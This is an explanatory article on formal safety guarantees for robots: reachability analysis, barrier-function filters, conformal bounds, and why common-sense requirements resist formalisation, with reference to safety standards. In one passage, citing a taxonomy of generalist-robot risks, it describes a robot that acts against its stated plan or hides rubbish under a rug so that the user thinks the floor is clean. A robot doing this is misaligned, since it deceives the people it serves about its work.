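# Robot safety guarantees in open-world settings when the safety specification is intangible

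## What does a safety guarantee for a robot promise?

A safety guarantee for a robot is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the robot will never enter a state that its designers have forbidden. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling physical systems, supplies such proofs for cars, drones, aircraft and walking machines. In principle, it can do so for any set of forbidden states that someone can write down, such as positions inside a wall or two aircraft less than five miles apart. But homes, hospitals and streets have many requirements that nobody has written down in that form. A robot should not carry a full mug over an open laptop, put a metal bowl in the microwave or drive under caution tape. Most adults know this but would struggle to express it as a set of positions and speeds. An intangible specification is a requirement of this kind, which people hold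 as common sense or convey through words, norms and examples.

Safety, in the narrow sense used here, requires that bad things do not happen. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this definition to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs. A separate property, liveness, requires that good things eventually happen. A robot that never moves can be safe in this sense, so a useful guarantee has to exclude the bad states and still leave the robot free to work.

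### What an engineer has to supply

*Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Robotics Lab, lists four ingredients: a state space, the dynamics, a model of the opponent (the disturbance) and a failure set.

The state, x, is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what happens next. Two position coordinates, a speed and a heading are often enough for a small wheeled robot. If a person shares the room, that person's position belongs in the list too, because the state describes both the robot and its surroundings.

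The dynamics are a rule f that takes the present state, the robot's command u and a disturbance d, and returns the next state. The disturbance stands for whatever the rule does not otherwise predict, such as a gust of wind, a worn motor, a slippery floor, a person who steps sideways, or modelling error. Nobody knows d in advance, so the engineer has to assume something about it, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, distinguish two ways of doing so. A robust guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances drawn from a bounded set. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a probability distribution over disturbances and promises safety with probability at least 1 − δ, so failures can happen at a rate of up to δ even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues find the second kind reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, because car crashes often result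 from rare events, which a guarantee with a small δ can still leave out.

The failure set, F, contains the states that the robot must never enter. Engineers encode it with a margin function l(x), which assigns a number to every state: negative inside F, zero or positive outside. The usual choice is a signed distance. If failure means touching a wall, l(x) is the gap between robot and wall, and a robot 30 centimetres away has a margin of 0.3. (Some authors count l(x) = 0 as failure and some do not. Nothing of substance hangs on it, but the inequalities below assume that they do not.)

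The first three ingredients describe physics and behaviour. Only the fourth, l(x), defines what counts as harm. If l(x) omits something about mugs, laptops or caution tape, the method can't take it into account, however carefully the other three are specified.

### Doomed states and the value function

Checking l(x) at every moment isn't enough to keep a robot out of F, because the robot can be outside F and already unable to avoid entering it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. So they separate the constraint set, which is everything outside F, from a safe set, which consists of states from which the robot can stay out of F for all future time.

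*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a braking problem. A vehicle approaching an obstacle can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so at speed v it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, or 3.6 metres at 6 m/s. At that speed, a vehicle 4 metres from the obstacle is safe, but one 3 metres away will crash, even though it is touching nothing and its margin of l(x) = 3 looks comfortable.

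Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the general method for finding such states. It replaces the present margin by the worst margin that still lies ahead:

V(x) = max over the robot's policies, min over disturbances, min over all times t ≥ 0, of l(x(t))

The smallest margin in a run of the system is its closest approach to failure. V(x) is this smallest margin for a run that starts at x, if the disturbance is the worst the model permits and the robot responds with the policy that keeps the margin as large as possible. For the braking vehicle at 6 m/s, V is the distance to the obstacle minus 3.6 metres. At 4 metres V = 0.4, and at 3 metres V = −0.6, although l is still positive there.

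If V(x) is zero or more, some policy keeps the margin from ever going negative under any disturbance within the bounds, so the robot never enters F. If V(x) is negative, some disturbance will cause a failure whatever the robot does. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are therefore the largest possible safe set. A robot that follows the best policy never leaves this set, because the worst margin over the rest of a run cannot be lower than the worst margin over the whole run. Control theorists call such a set invariant, and every later construction relies on this property.

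In discrete time the computation runs backwards from a horizon, where V equals l, one step at a time:

V(x) now = min { l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(next state) }

The value of a state is its own safety margin or the value of the best next state the robot can secure, whichever is lower. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present the continuous version of this rule as a game between two players and illustrate it with two aircraft. The failure set contains every state in which the aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally, the limit set by the US aviation authority. One aircraft chooses the command, and the other acts as the disturbance, which may adapt to the command at each instant. Wind cannot adapt in this way, but Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption because a worst-case guarantee must cover whichever possible disturbance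 happens to be worst for the chosen command.

This generality requires a lot of computation because standard solvers lay a grid over the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables need 10¹² points, and an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Neural networks can approximate V for many more variables, and these approximations often work well, but a filter that relies on a learned V carries no guarantee unless someone verifies it separately. This matters for the household case, where far more than six variables can affect whether something spills or a glass breaks.

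### Filters and barrier functions

Once an engineer knows the safe set, any controller can perform the task. This controller, called the nominal controller, might be a planner, a neural network or a person with a joystick, and nobody needs to prove anything about it. A safety filter between the nominal controller and the motors passes each command on if it is safe and changes it otherwise.

The simplest version of the filter passes the nominal command if it would keep V at or above zero in the next state, even under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest available command. No filter can interfere less often, but the interventions are abrupt. If the nominal controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, the filter switches back and forth between the two commands, making the machine chatter.

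Control barrier functions give a gentler intervention and often avoid the computation of V altogether. The idea goes back to a theorem that the mathematician Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Take a smooth function h that is non-negative exactly on the set to be protected. Apart from a technical condition on its slope at the boundary, the system stays in the set if and only if h does not decrease at the boundary, where h = 0. Nagumo's theorem leaves open what should happen in the interior. Some earlier methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is safe and rather silly: a robot under that rule could never get closer to a wall than it already was. The modern condition, as Ames and colleagues state it, requires that at every state some available command u satisfy

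rate of change of h under u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and on it not at all. Ames and colleagues give the theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying this inequality keeps the system in the set. They add a useful extra: if noise or model error knocks the system slightly outside, the same inequality drives it back.

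Any α of the right shape will work. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that in practice it is often a constant times h. For example, suppose a controller directly sets the speed of a point robot that must not cross a boundary. Let h be the robot's distance from the boundary in metres and let α(h) = 0.25h. The robot may then approach at no more than 0.25h metres per second, which is 0.5 m/s at 2 metres, 0.25 m/s at 1 metre and 2.5 cm/s at 10 centimetres. If it starts 2 metres away and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, it is about 74 centimetres from the boundary after four seconds and 16 centimetres after ten, and it never reaches the boundary.

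The filter turns this inequality into a small optimisation problem, which the robot solves afresh at each control step:

choose u to minimise ‖u − nominal command‖², subject to the barrier condition

At 2 metres, a nominal command of 0.3 m/s towards the boundary is left unchanged, as is any command to back away. A command of 0.8 m/s is reduced to 0.5 m/s, the closest permitted value. Finding the closest permitted command is a quadratic program for the large class of machines whose response is linear in the command. Computers can solve this standard type of problem fast enough to control the motors in real time. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied the method to adaptive cruise control. They treated the driver's chosen speed as a soft goal and the gap to the car in front as a hard constraint, so the program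 departs from the chosen speed whenever the two conflict.

The example also shows two ways to get such a proof wrong. The first is to ignore the time between commands. The proof holds only if the robot adjusts its speed continuously, but a real robot holds each command for a moment. At 0.5 m/s from 2 metres, a robot that updated its command only every four seconds would be at the boundary by the next update. Hsu and colleagues therefore require α(h) to be less than h divided by the length of the control cycle. The second is to ignore inertia. If the controller sets acceleration instead of speed, distance alone no longer works as h, because no command can change the approach speed instantly. Hess and colleagues use distance minus stopping distance, h = distance − v²/(2 × 5). This is the V of the previous example, and it works as h because V is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth.

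They compare the two kinds of filter on a vehicle that starts 8 metres from the obstacle at 6 m/s under a nominal controller that never brakes. The switching filter does nothing until the last safe moment, 3.6 metres out, and then brakes at the 5 m/s² limit. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier filter starts braking earlier, at 6.6 metres by their formula, and brakes more smoothly, without reaching the limit. Both vehicles avoid the obstacle, but a passenger would probably prefer the one with the barrier filter.

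Finding a valid h is the hard part, because no general recipe exists for complicated machines and the functions that engineers construct by hand tend to protect a set of states much smaller than it needs to be. The optimisation can also have no solution, because safety constraints can conflict with the limits of the motors and leave no permitted command (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*).

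A third design plans ahead at run time. At each step it looks for a short sequence of commands that ends in a state known to be safe, typically a standstill, and whose first command is as close as possible to the nominal one. In the version that Hess and colleagues simulate, the plan covers 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 1.5 seconds in total. The brakes can reduce speed by 7.5 m/s in that time, so the filter can handle any state in the safe set up to that speed without anyone computing the set beforehand.

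All of these filters work in the same way, and Hsu and colleagues prove one theorem that covers them. A filter always has a fallback (braking, hovering, steering away) and permits a command only if the fallback would still work afterwards. So if the fallback works at the start, it works at every later step, though the robot might never use it.

This reasoning also applies to a building the robot has never seen. In one example, a robot with known dynamics enters an unmapped but static space and treats every spot as forbidden until its sensors show it to be free. It accepts a command only if it could still brake to a stop afterwards within the known free space. A safety guarantee is therefore possible without a map, provided that a sensor reading can show whether a given spot is forbidden. A reading can usually show whether a patch of floor is occupied, but it is much less clear what reading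 would show whether a drawer is private.

### Error bounds from data

All the proofs so far need a numerical bound on disturbances and errors. An engineer can often use physics to justify a bound for wind or friction, but not for the error of a neural network that estimates the distance to a person from a camera image. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead obtains a bound from held-out examples, without assuming anything about the network's internals.

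Suppose the worry is that the network overstates distances. The engineer collects 99 images not used in training, measures the true distance in each, and records how much the network overstated it. These 99 numbers are the calibration scores. For an error rate of 10%, the engineer sorts them and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 12 centimetres, the robot subtracts 12 centimetres from every later estimate, and with probability at least 90% the corrected distance to the next person is no greater than the true distance.

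The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores because the next, unseen score brings the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes the new score from the others, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. It lies at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or less, which has a 90 in 100 chance (ties can only raise it). In general, with n calibration scores and an error rate of ε, the threshold is the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where the extra 1 counts the new score.

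By the same formula, a lower error rate requires more examples. With 99 scores, an error rate of 1% already requires setting the threshold at the largest score. For an error rate of 0.1%, the engineer needs at least 999 examples. With fewer, the method can return only an infinite threshold, which satisfies the guarantee but is not much help.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones is called exchangeability. If someone shuffled all 100 cases together, no one could pick out the new one except by chance. Images from the same kitchen, with the same people and range of lighting, might satisfy this assumption, but moving the robot to a different house may well break it.

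Even where the guarantee holds, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and possible next cases, so the network could do badly on every image of a crouching child and still meet the target. The actual error rate also varies with the particular set of 99 examples, though it typically lies within a few percentage points of 10%. That 10% is how often one estimate, corrected once, will still be too generous. It is not a collision rate, because whether a collision follows depends on the filter, the speed and what the robot does next.

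### If the model, the perception and the failure set are right

Every guarantee in this section is conditional. The robot stays safe, with certainty or with the stated probability, if the dynamics and disturbance models are right, the robot perceives its state correctly, the failure set contains everything that counts as failure, and the robot starts inside the safe set with a working filter. Hsu and colleagues object to critics who accuse the field of promising absolute safety. They argue that a guarantee states the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failures. Engineers of self-driving cars call such a set of conditions the operational design domain and write it out in detail, including the weather and the time of day.

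The classical theory assumes that the robot's state is known exactly, so it leaves out errors in perception. Paudel and Borquez (2026) explain in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* why running the same filter on an estimate of the state is unsound. The true state may cross the boundary of the unsafe set before the estimate reaches it. The estimation error also changes as measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may be too small two seconds later. They instead compute reachability over the estimate and its uncertainty together, which enlarges the unsafe set where the state estimate is more uncertain. In their simulations, this nearly eliminates the collisions that occur with a filter that treats the estimate as exact.

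They prove safety with a chosen probability at each instant, and they state that they do not prove it for a whole run. If errors at different instants were independent, a run of a hundred instants, each safe with 99% probability, would be safe throughout only about 37% of the time. Real errors tend to persist from one instant to the next, so the true figure will be different, but the per-instant guarantee does not provide it.

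Hess and colleagues express the same conditions in the terms of industrial safety standards, which treat risk as a product of four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to lead to a critical event, how likely that event is to be uncontrollable, and how likely severe harm is to follow. A filter acts mainly on the third factor and ideally reduces it to zero, provided that the harmful states, the disturbances and the machine's limits are fully known and accurately measured. They regard this as an idealisation. They also assign hazard identification to other parts of the development process, so the filter depends on that work for a complete list of hazards.

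Their braking vehicle example shows why each condition matters. At 6 m/s, the switching filter starts braking 3.6 metres from a wall, assuming the brakes can slow the vehicle at 5 m/s². If the floor is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at about 2.7 m/s. If the brakes work as assumed but the sensor overstates the distance by half a metre, it hits at about 2.2 m/s. If the brakes and sensor are perfect but someone has stretched caution tape across the corridor a metre before the wall, the vehicle goes through the tape at 3.2 m/s and stops at the wall, as the proof guarantees.

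## What makes a specification intangible, and why can the rules not be listed in advance?

The vehicle that drives through the caution tape still satisfies its safety proof, because nobody included the tape in the failure set. Adding any single hazard to the set, such as the tape, a mug over a laptop or a metal bowl in a microwave, fixes that case. But listing hazards fails as a general policy because the list has no natural end, and because nobody could say exactly what to write for some of the entries.

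The word "intangible" for such requirements comes from ICRA's *Robot Safety Under Uncertainty from Intangible Specifications* (2025), a one-day workshop that took place on 19 May 2025 at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation. The organisers apply it to safety constraints that people may not have stated as mathematical expressions. On the workshop's own page, ICRA (2025), they list four forms in which such constraints reach an engineer:

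- Natural language. A householder tells the robot to keep away from the good china, and it has to work out which plates those are and how close is too close.
- Semantic concepts, meaning categories that depend on what a thing is or is for, such as "sharp", "fragile" or "private".
- Anomalies in sensor data. A wheel motor draws far more current than the floor should require, which suggests that something is wrong without identifying it.
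- Demonstrations and prior experience. Someone carries twenty full cups across a room and never takes one over the sofa, so the rule has to be inferred from the routes they avoided.

The organisers described techniques for identifying such constraints, or for carrying uncertainty through them, as largely unexplored. They also asked reviewers to consider how each submission quantified the ambiguity in its specification. The classical theory cannot represent that ambiguity, because l(x) classifies every state as either inside or outside the failure set.

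In her abstract for the workshop, Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the difficulty lies in writing down the constraints. Safe control allows any set of states to be forbidden, so in theory it can express almost anything, but in practice engineers have used it only in highly controlled settings. One of her examples is that a robot should hand over a sharp object with the edge facing away from the receiver. This rule is easy to write as a limit on the angle between the blade and the person's hand, but the robot can apply it only after recognising the knife, finding its edge and working out that a handover is taking place.

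### What the list of numbers leaves out

In the classical theory, the state has to contain enough information to predict what happens next and to decide whether it counts as harm. But many everyday requirements depend on facts that no one thought to include in the state.

Some of these facts concern the context. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that turns off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. The switch, the arm and the motion are the same on a maintenance day and an ordinary day. An engineer who wants l(x) to be positive on one day and negative on the other has to include the maintenance schedule in x.

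Other facts are physical but hidden. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an empty cup and a cup of water require different motions near electronics. If the cup is opaque, the two would look the same to a camera viewing them from the side.

Whether an action is safe can also depend on what happened earlier. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse the cloth, but is interrupted. Later someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not paint remains inside. A task log entry that reads "cleaned" isn't enough to show that the cloth is clean, because the robot may have recorded a rinse that it never finished. The paint is part of the room's physical state, but the only clue to it is what happened earlier.

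In principle, the schedule, the water and the paint can each be handled by adding a variable. But each added variable makes the safe set harder to compute, and the grid method reaches its practical limit at about six variables. Someone also has to think of each variable beforehand.

### The lamp and the pitcher

Relations between objects are especially easy to miss. In Tsai and colleagues' central hypothetical example, someone asks a household robot to move a desk lamp. The robot may have handled lamps and glassware before, but this time the lamp's cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table.

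A made-up example shows how a correctly working filter can let the pitcher fall. Suppose the lamp starts 15 centimetres from the pitcher, the cord between them has 20 centimetres of slack, and the centre of the pitcher is 10 centimetres from the table edge. The robot carries the lamp straight away from the pitcher and over that edge. The failure set consists of states in which the arm or lamp touches the pitcher, so l(x) is the pitcher's clearance from the arm and lamp.

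The clearance starts at 15 centimetres and rises to 35 as the slack runs out. Then the cord pulls tight and the pitcher slides after the lamp, so the clearance stays at 35. After sliding ten centimetres, the pitcher goes over the edge. The clearance never drops below its starting value, and every command passes the filter's test.

Adding the pitcher's fall to the failure set isn't enough to prevent this. Let l(x) instead be the distance from the centre of the pitcher to the edge, which is 10 centimetres at the start. If the dynamics model treats the lamp and the pitcher as unconnected, it predicts that the pitcher will stay put wherever the lamp goes, so V(x) is 10 centimetres and every command still passes. The model must also include the cord. With the cord included, the fall is easy to prevent. Let h be the remaining slack, and a barrier condition will slow the lamp and stop it before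 the cord pulls tight.

Tsai and colleagues distinguish between these faults. If the robot misses the connection between the cord and the pitcher, it has failed at grounding, which means tying a rule to the particular objects and relations in front of it. If it represents the connection but still pulls the pitcher down, it has failed to predict the effect, form the constraint or enforce it. If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, they want it to look from another angle or ask the user before moving anything.

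They also propose a test to distinguish a robot that understands the cord from one that is merely careful around glass. The request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same in every trial, and only the route of the cord changes. A robot that moves the lamp the same way every time has not taken the cord into account.

### Late harm and unsettled standards

Another example from Sinha and colleagues is a robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater. The robot causes no collision and applies no excessive force when it lets go of the blanket. The harm comes later, perhaps after the robot has left the room.

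The definition of V(x) covers this case in principle, since it takes the worst margin over all future time, but using it would require a dynamics model that includes heat and fabric. The planning filter that Hess and colleagues simulated looks 1.5 seconds ahead, which is long enough for braking but too short for a smouldering blanket. Over a longer horizon, the disturbance includes whatever people do in the meantime. Somebody could knock over almost anything within an hour, so guaranteeing safety in the worst case would mean never letting the robot put down a glass. The engineer therefore has to assume something about how people behave, and the guarantee depends on that assumption.

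Everyone agrees on what counts as harm with the blanket, but Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider cases where people don't in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They quote the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. No sensor measures whether a risk is unreasonable, because the standard defines an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

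An automated driving system could halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die now, 40 of them pedestrians. Some people would call this a great improvement and others would find it unacceptable. A better dynamics model would not settle the argument, because both sides could accept all its predictions and still disagree.

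### How long would the list be?

Suppose a team tries to list the rules for one home with 100 kinds of object and ten relations between them, such as on, inside, under, leaning against and tied to. Order matters, because a mug on a laptop is different from a laptop on a mug, so there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs. With ten relations, the team has 99,000 arrangements to judge.

Context multiplies the number again. Just five yes-or-no facts, such as whether a child is in the room or whether the stove is on, combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, bringing the total to about 3.2 million cases. A person who judged one every ten seconds would need 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the total.

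A list of pairs would still leave out the lamp's danger, which depends on a chain of three objects (lamp, cord and pitcher). One hundred kinds of object form 970,200 ordered triples. With ten possible relations at each of the two links and the same 32 contexts, that makes about 3.1 billion cases, which would take the same person over 4,000 years to get through.

In practice, people would skip the harmless cases, which are almost all of them, and cover the rest with general rules. A rule such as "keep liquids away from electronics" replaces thousands of entries. But it needs exceptions for an empty cup and a waterproof radio, and a damp sponge is debatable. The robot can also apply the rule only if it can tell which things contain liquid. General rules therefore make the list much shorter but leave more for the robot to decide on the spot.

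How much the missing entries matter depends on how the risk is spread among them. Koopman and Widen describe a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very large number of hazards each occur very rarely. Suppose a robot faces a hazardous situation on average once every ten days. If ten hazards account for this equally, each with a chance of 1 in 100 per day, then fixing nine of them leaves one hazardous situation every hundred days. If 100,000 hazards contribute equally to the same total, each has a chance of 1 in a million per day. Fixing a thousand of those would take great effort but reduce the total by only 1%.

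Heavy tails also limit what testing can reveal. If a team runs a hundred such robots for a hundred days, or 10,000 robot-days in total, each of these hazards has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once.

Tsai and colleagues therefore define open-world safety without requiring a complete list of rules. They define it as the preservation of specified safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, including those in which the robot cannot finish its task. Someone still has to specify the requirement, for instance that the robot must not spill a hot drink on anyone. The robot then has to meet it when a chair blocks the route, when the floor is more slippery than expected, or when a new task arrives while it is still holding the drink. If it abandons the delivery and sets the drink down safely, it has met the safety requirement even though it failed the task.

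The safety claim covers physical harm to people, animals, property and the robot itself, and leaves out privacy unless a breach leads to physical harm. It does not promise safe behaviour in every possible home. It assumes that the robot's task software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely. Within those limits, protection should have two properties. Protection validity means that the constraints now in force express the right requirement, and protection viability means that the robot can still satisfy them.

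### Physical and semantic safety

Sinha, Bajcsy and colleagues write more broadly about generalist robots, which attempt to carry out any instruction given in ordinary language. They sort the risks into three categories.

A hazard is contextual when safety depends on the wider situation as well as the robot's physical state. Safety from these hazards divides into physical safety, which means avoiding an unsafe set of physical states, and semantic safety, which means respecting common-sense constraints about the world. Handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old violates a semantic constraint. The geometry of the handover is harmless, but people eat blueberries and small children can choke on them.

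Misalignment covers behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm. A robot may plan correctly to fetch a bag of crisps and then crush them in its grip. It may also act against its own stated plan, or sweep rubbish under the rug and leave the user thinking the floor is clean. Sinha and colleagues also include rudeness, such as a robot rolling its eyes at its owner.

Adversarial actors are people who misuse or attack a robot. An attacker might edit a warning sign out of the robot's camera images so that it enters a hazardous area.

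The headings overlap. Cutting a building's power outside scheduled maintenance is an example of context in the paper's abstract and of misaligned reasoning later on. The overlap is a minor defect, since the same act can be dangerous because of its context and also a sign that the robot's reasoning ignores a norm. Contextual hazards matter most for the question of writing failure sets.

Sinha and colleagues place physical and semantic safety on one spectrum rather than treating them as separate kinds, because semantic mistakes have physical consequences and avoiding a physical hazard can require knowing what things are. The spectrum's two axes are how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between the violation and the harm. An arm that hits a wall is low on both. The blanket on the heater is higher on both, because seeing the danger requires knowing what heaters do,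 and the danger takes time to develop.

Context dependence and time horizon can vary independently. The blueberry's risk depends heavily on context, since an adult can eat it safely but a child may choke within seconds. A motor that slowly overheats takes a long time to cause damage, but an engineer can predict that damage from temperature alone. Context dependence seems to better explain why a requirement is hard to write down, while the time horizon matters more for the kind of prediction the robot needs.

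Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum. The case in favour rests on the generality Bajcsy described. If a violation has a physical consequence, some set of physical states contains it, and reachability and barrier functions work on any set. The lamp example supports this view, because an ordinary barrier function was enough once the model included the cord. On this view, semantics affects where the constraint comes from, but the way it is enforced need not change.

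Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the clean formalisms of physical safety often fall short here. They consider it extremely hard to define a state space that captures both the physical and semantic aspects of a scene, and infeasible to list the constraints. Even if a set exists in principle, it is of little help to an engineer who cannot describe it or compute with it.

Some requirements also don't concern the states of any single robot. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the San Francisco Fire Department occurred near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. If that concentration is unacceptable, the failure lies in the pattern across the fleet, which could persist even if every vehicle stayed out of its own failure set.

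Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what "one set of methods" includes. The same enforcement methods may well apply to all the hazards that can arise in one robot's future, but the methods for discovering the constraints have to differ, since a laser scanner that detects walls cannot determine that a child is one year old. Neither enforcement nor discovery methods would cover patterns across a fleet or disputes about what counts as acceptable.

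### Standards that start from a list of hazards

Manufacturers of commercial robots follow safety standards that depend on someone having identified the hazards beforehand. In the car industry, according to Koopman and Widen, engineers usually identify the hazards, analyse the risk of each one and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. They then treat the vehicle as safe.

For robots in homes and other non-industrial settings, the corresponding standard is ISO 13482. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2014), covers personal care robots. It distinguishes mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers, and lists significant hazards in an annex.

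The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), keeps this structure. It applies to the significant hazards in its roughly seven-page Annex A. The main text covers hazards such as batteries, noise, extreme temperatures, instability while carrying loads and collisions. For most, it starts with inherently safe design, then adds safeguards, information for users and verification. "Autonomous decisions and actions" has its own clause, about one page long.

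The annex's seven pages can't be fairly compared with the 3.1 billion arrangements, because the annex lists types of hazard and leaves the combinations to the manufacturer. ISO acknowledges that hazards vary with the robot and its use, and expects a risk assessment for the particular application. Whoever does that assessment would still have to think of the cord. The 2014 edition included domestic animals and property where appropriate, but the 2024 draft is limited primarily to human safety, so a broken pitcher might fall outside its scope unless someone steps on the glass.

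Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the 2014 edition implicitly assumes public spaces present the same hazards as homes and offices, and that it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They say it neglects three features of public spaces: crowds, social norms (including the distances people keep from one another) and people who misbehave around robots.

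A companion paper by the same group, *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (2021), shows how one such hazard can lead to another. In an imagined scene, a humanoid robot carrying luggage follows a powered wheelchair through an airport. The robot gently touches the shoulder of a woman blocking its way and asks her to let it through. She turns abruptly and knocks the robot off balance, so it throws its arms forward to recover and hits a passer-by. The arm yields on contact, as a safe arm should, but the recoil sends the robot toppling towards the wheelchair. The wheelchair jerks forward to protect its user and rolls over an elderly person's foot.

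Nearly every reaction in this sequence is a safety function working as intended. All of them could pass a check against a hazard list that treated falls, arm contact and collisions separately. The severity also depends on who the bystander is and what they are wearing. Salvini and colleagues observe that the injury might have been minor if the bystander had been wearing ski boots.

The revision may not address this criticism. Its 2024 draft includes clauses on collisions and on people's awareness of robots, but no clause heading mentions crowds or social norms. The draft no longer covers person carriers, and it adds requirements for cyber security and for robots that use lifts. One annex relates the draft to the European Machinery Directive of 2006, and another relates it to the European Machinery Regulation 2023/1230.

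ISO then registered a final draft of the text for formal approval on 24 July 2025. Its catalogue entry for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed that draft as in the approval phase in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the standard has either been published or soon will be. ISO is also working on *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard covering requirements common to industrial and service robots, which was still a working draft in April 2026.

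A safety standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, is still being developed. ISO approved the work in May 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's *Humanoid Safety Standards in the Making* (2026, in Korean), and more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard around May 2028. Because the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, the project covers industrial mobile robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, whatever their shape. Cutting the power is the traditional way to make a robot safe, but it can cause an accident when the robot has to balance.

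### Should safety be redefined?

Koopman and Widen think that better hazard lists would still leave the definitions too narrow. They think ISO 26262 rests on an implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A companion standard, ISO 21448, allows for gaps in the specification but relies on developers to close enough of them before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can do this where hazards are heavy-tailed. They prefer UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that requires developers to consider the system's total risk and to keep monitoring the system after deployment.

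Koopman and Widen draw their evidence from incidents on public roads. Robotaxis have dragged emergency tape and downed power lines along the street, and one drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. They explain that a perception system may correctly classify yellow tape as flimsy plastic that poses no collision threat, but miss that it means "keep out". Other robotaxis blocked emergency crews by stopping when they could not handle a situation safely. None of the reported interference definitively caused an injury, but the crews lost time and attention.

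One proposal defines safety as the satisfaction of a set of safety constraints, rather than as risk reduction alone. An acceptable level of risk is usually one of these constraints. Others can come from law, ethics or anyone the system might harm, and can apply to patterns of harm as well as single events. The proposed definitions no longer limit safety to a specified environment, and they require engineers to keep finding and reducing hazards throughout the life of the system.

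Koopman and Widen argue that reading the old definition more broadly would not be enough, even though it already refers to societal moral concepts, because companies have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading makes compliance cheapest. This is a good reason for plainer wording, but a control engineer needs each constraint as a function of the state, and the new wording, "acceptable to the people affected", is no easier to compute than "unreasonable risk". Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

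They do show how a broad concern can sometimes become a usable rule. They concede that developers usually lack the resources to analyse every way in which a robotaxi might interfere with a city's emergency services. They suggest constraints on behaviour instead, such as pulling out of the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the software estimates. This rule can be stated in one sentence, and a vehicle can check most of it with a camera and a microphone. They suggested it after the fire department had reported its 74 incidents.

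## Can a robot learn from camera images what a failure looks like?

"Don't spill the sweets" is harder to turn into something a robot can check than the fire-engine rule. A margin function for it would need the position of every sweet inside a soft bag, and the dynamics would have to predict how the bag folds and the sweets slide. But a person can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a constraint from such judgements. A person labels images as failures or not, a classifier learns from the labels, and the classifier's output replaces l(x). The latent safety filter then applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability inside a learned model of the scene.

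### From labelled images to a filter

The learned model is a world model, which has two main parts. An encoder compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A transition model takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state. Training requires recordings of what the cameras showed and what the robot did, but no equations of motion. The transition model predicts the next latent state for each recorded step, and training adjusts it until its predictions are close to the latent states the encoder computes from the images that followed.

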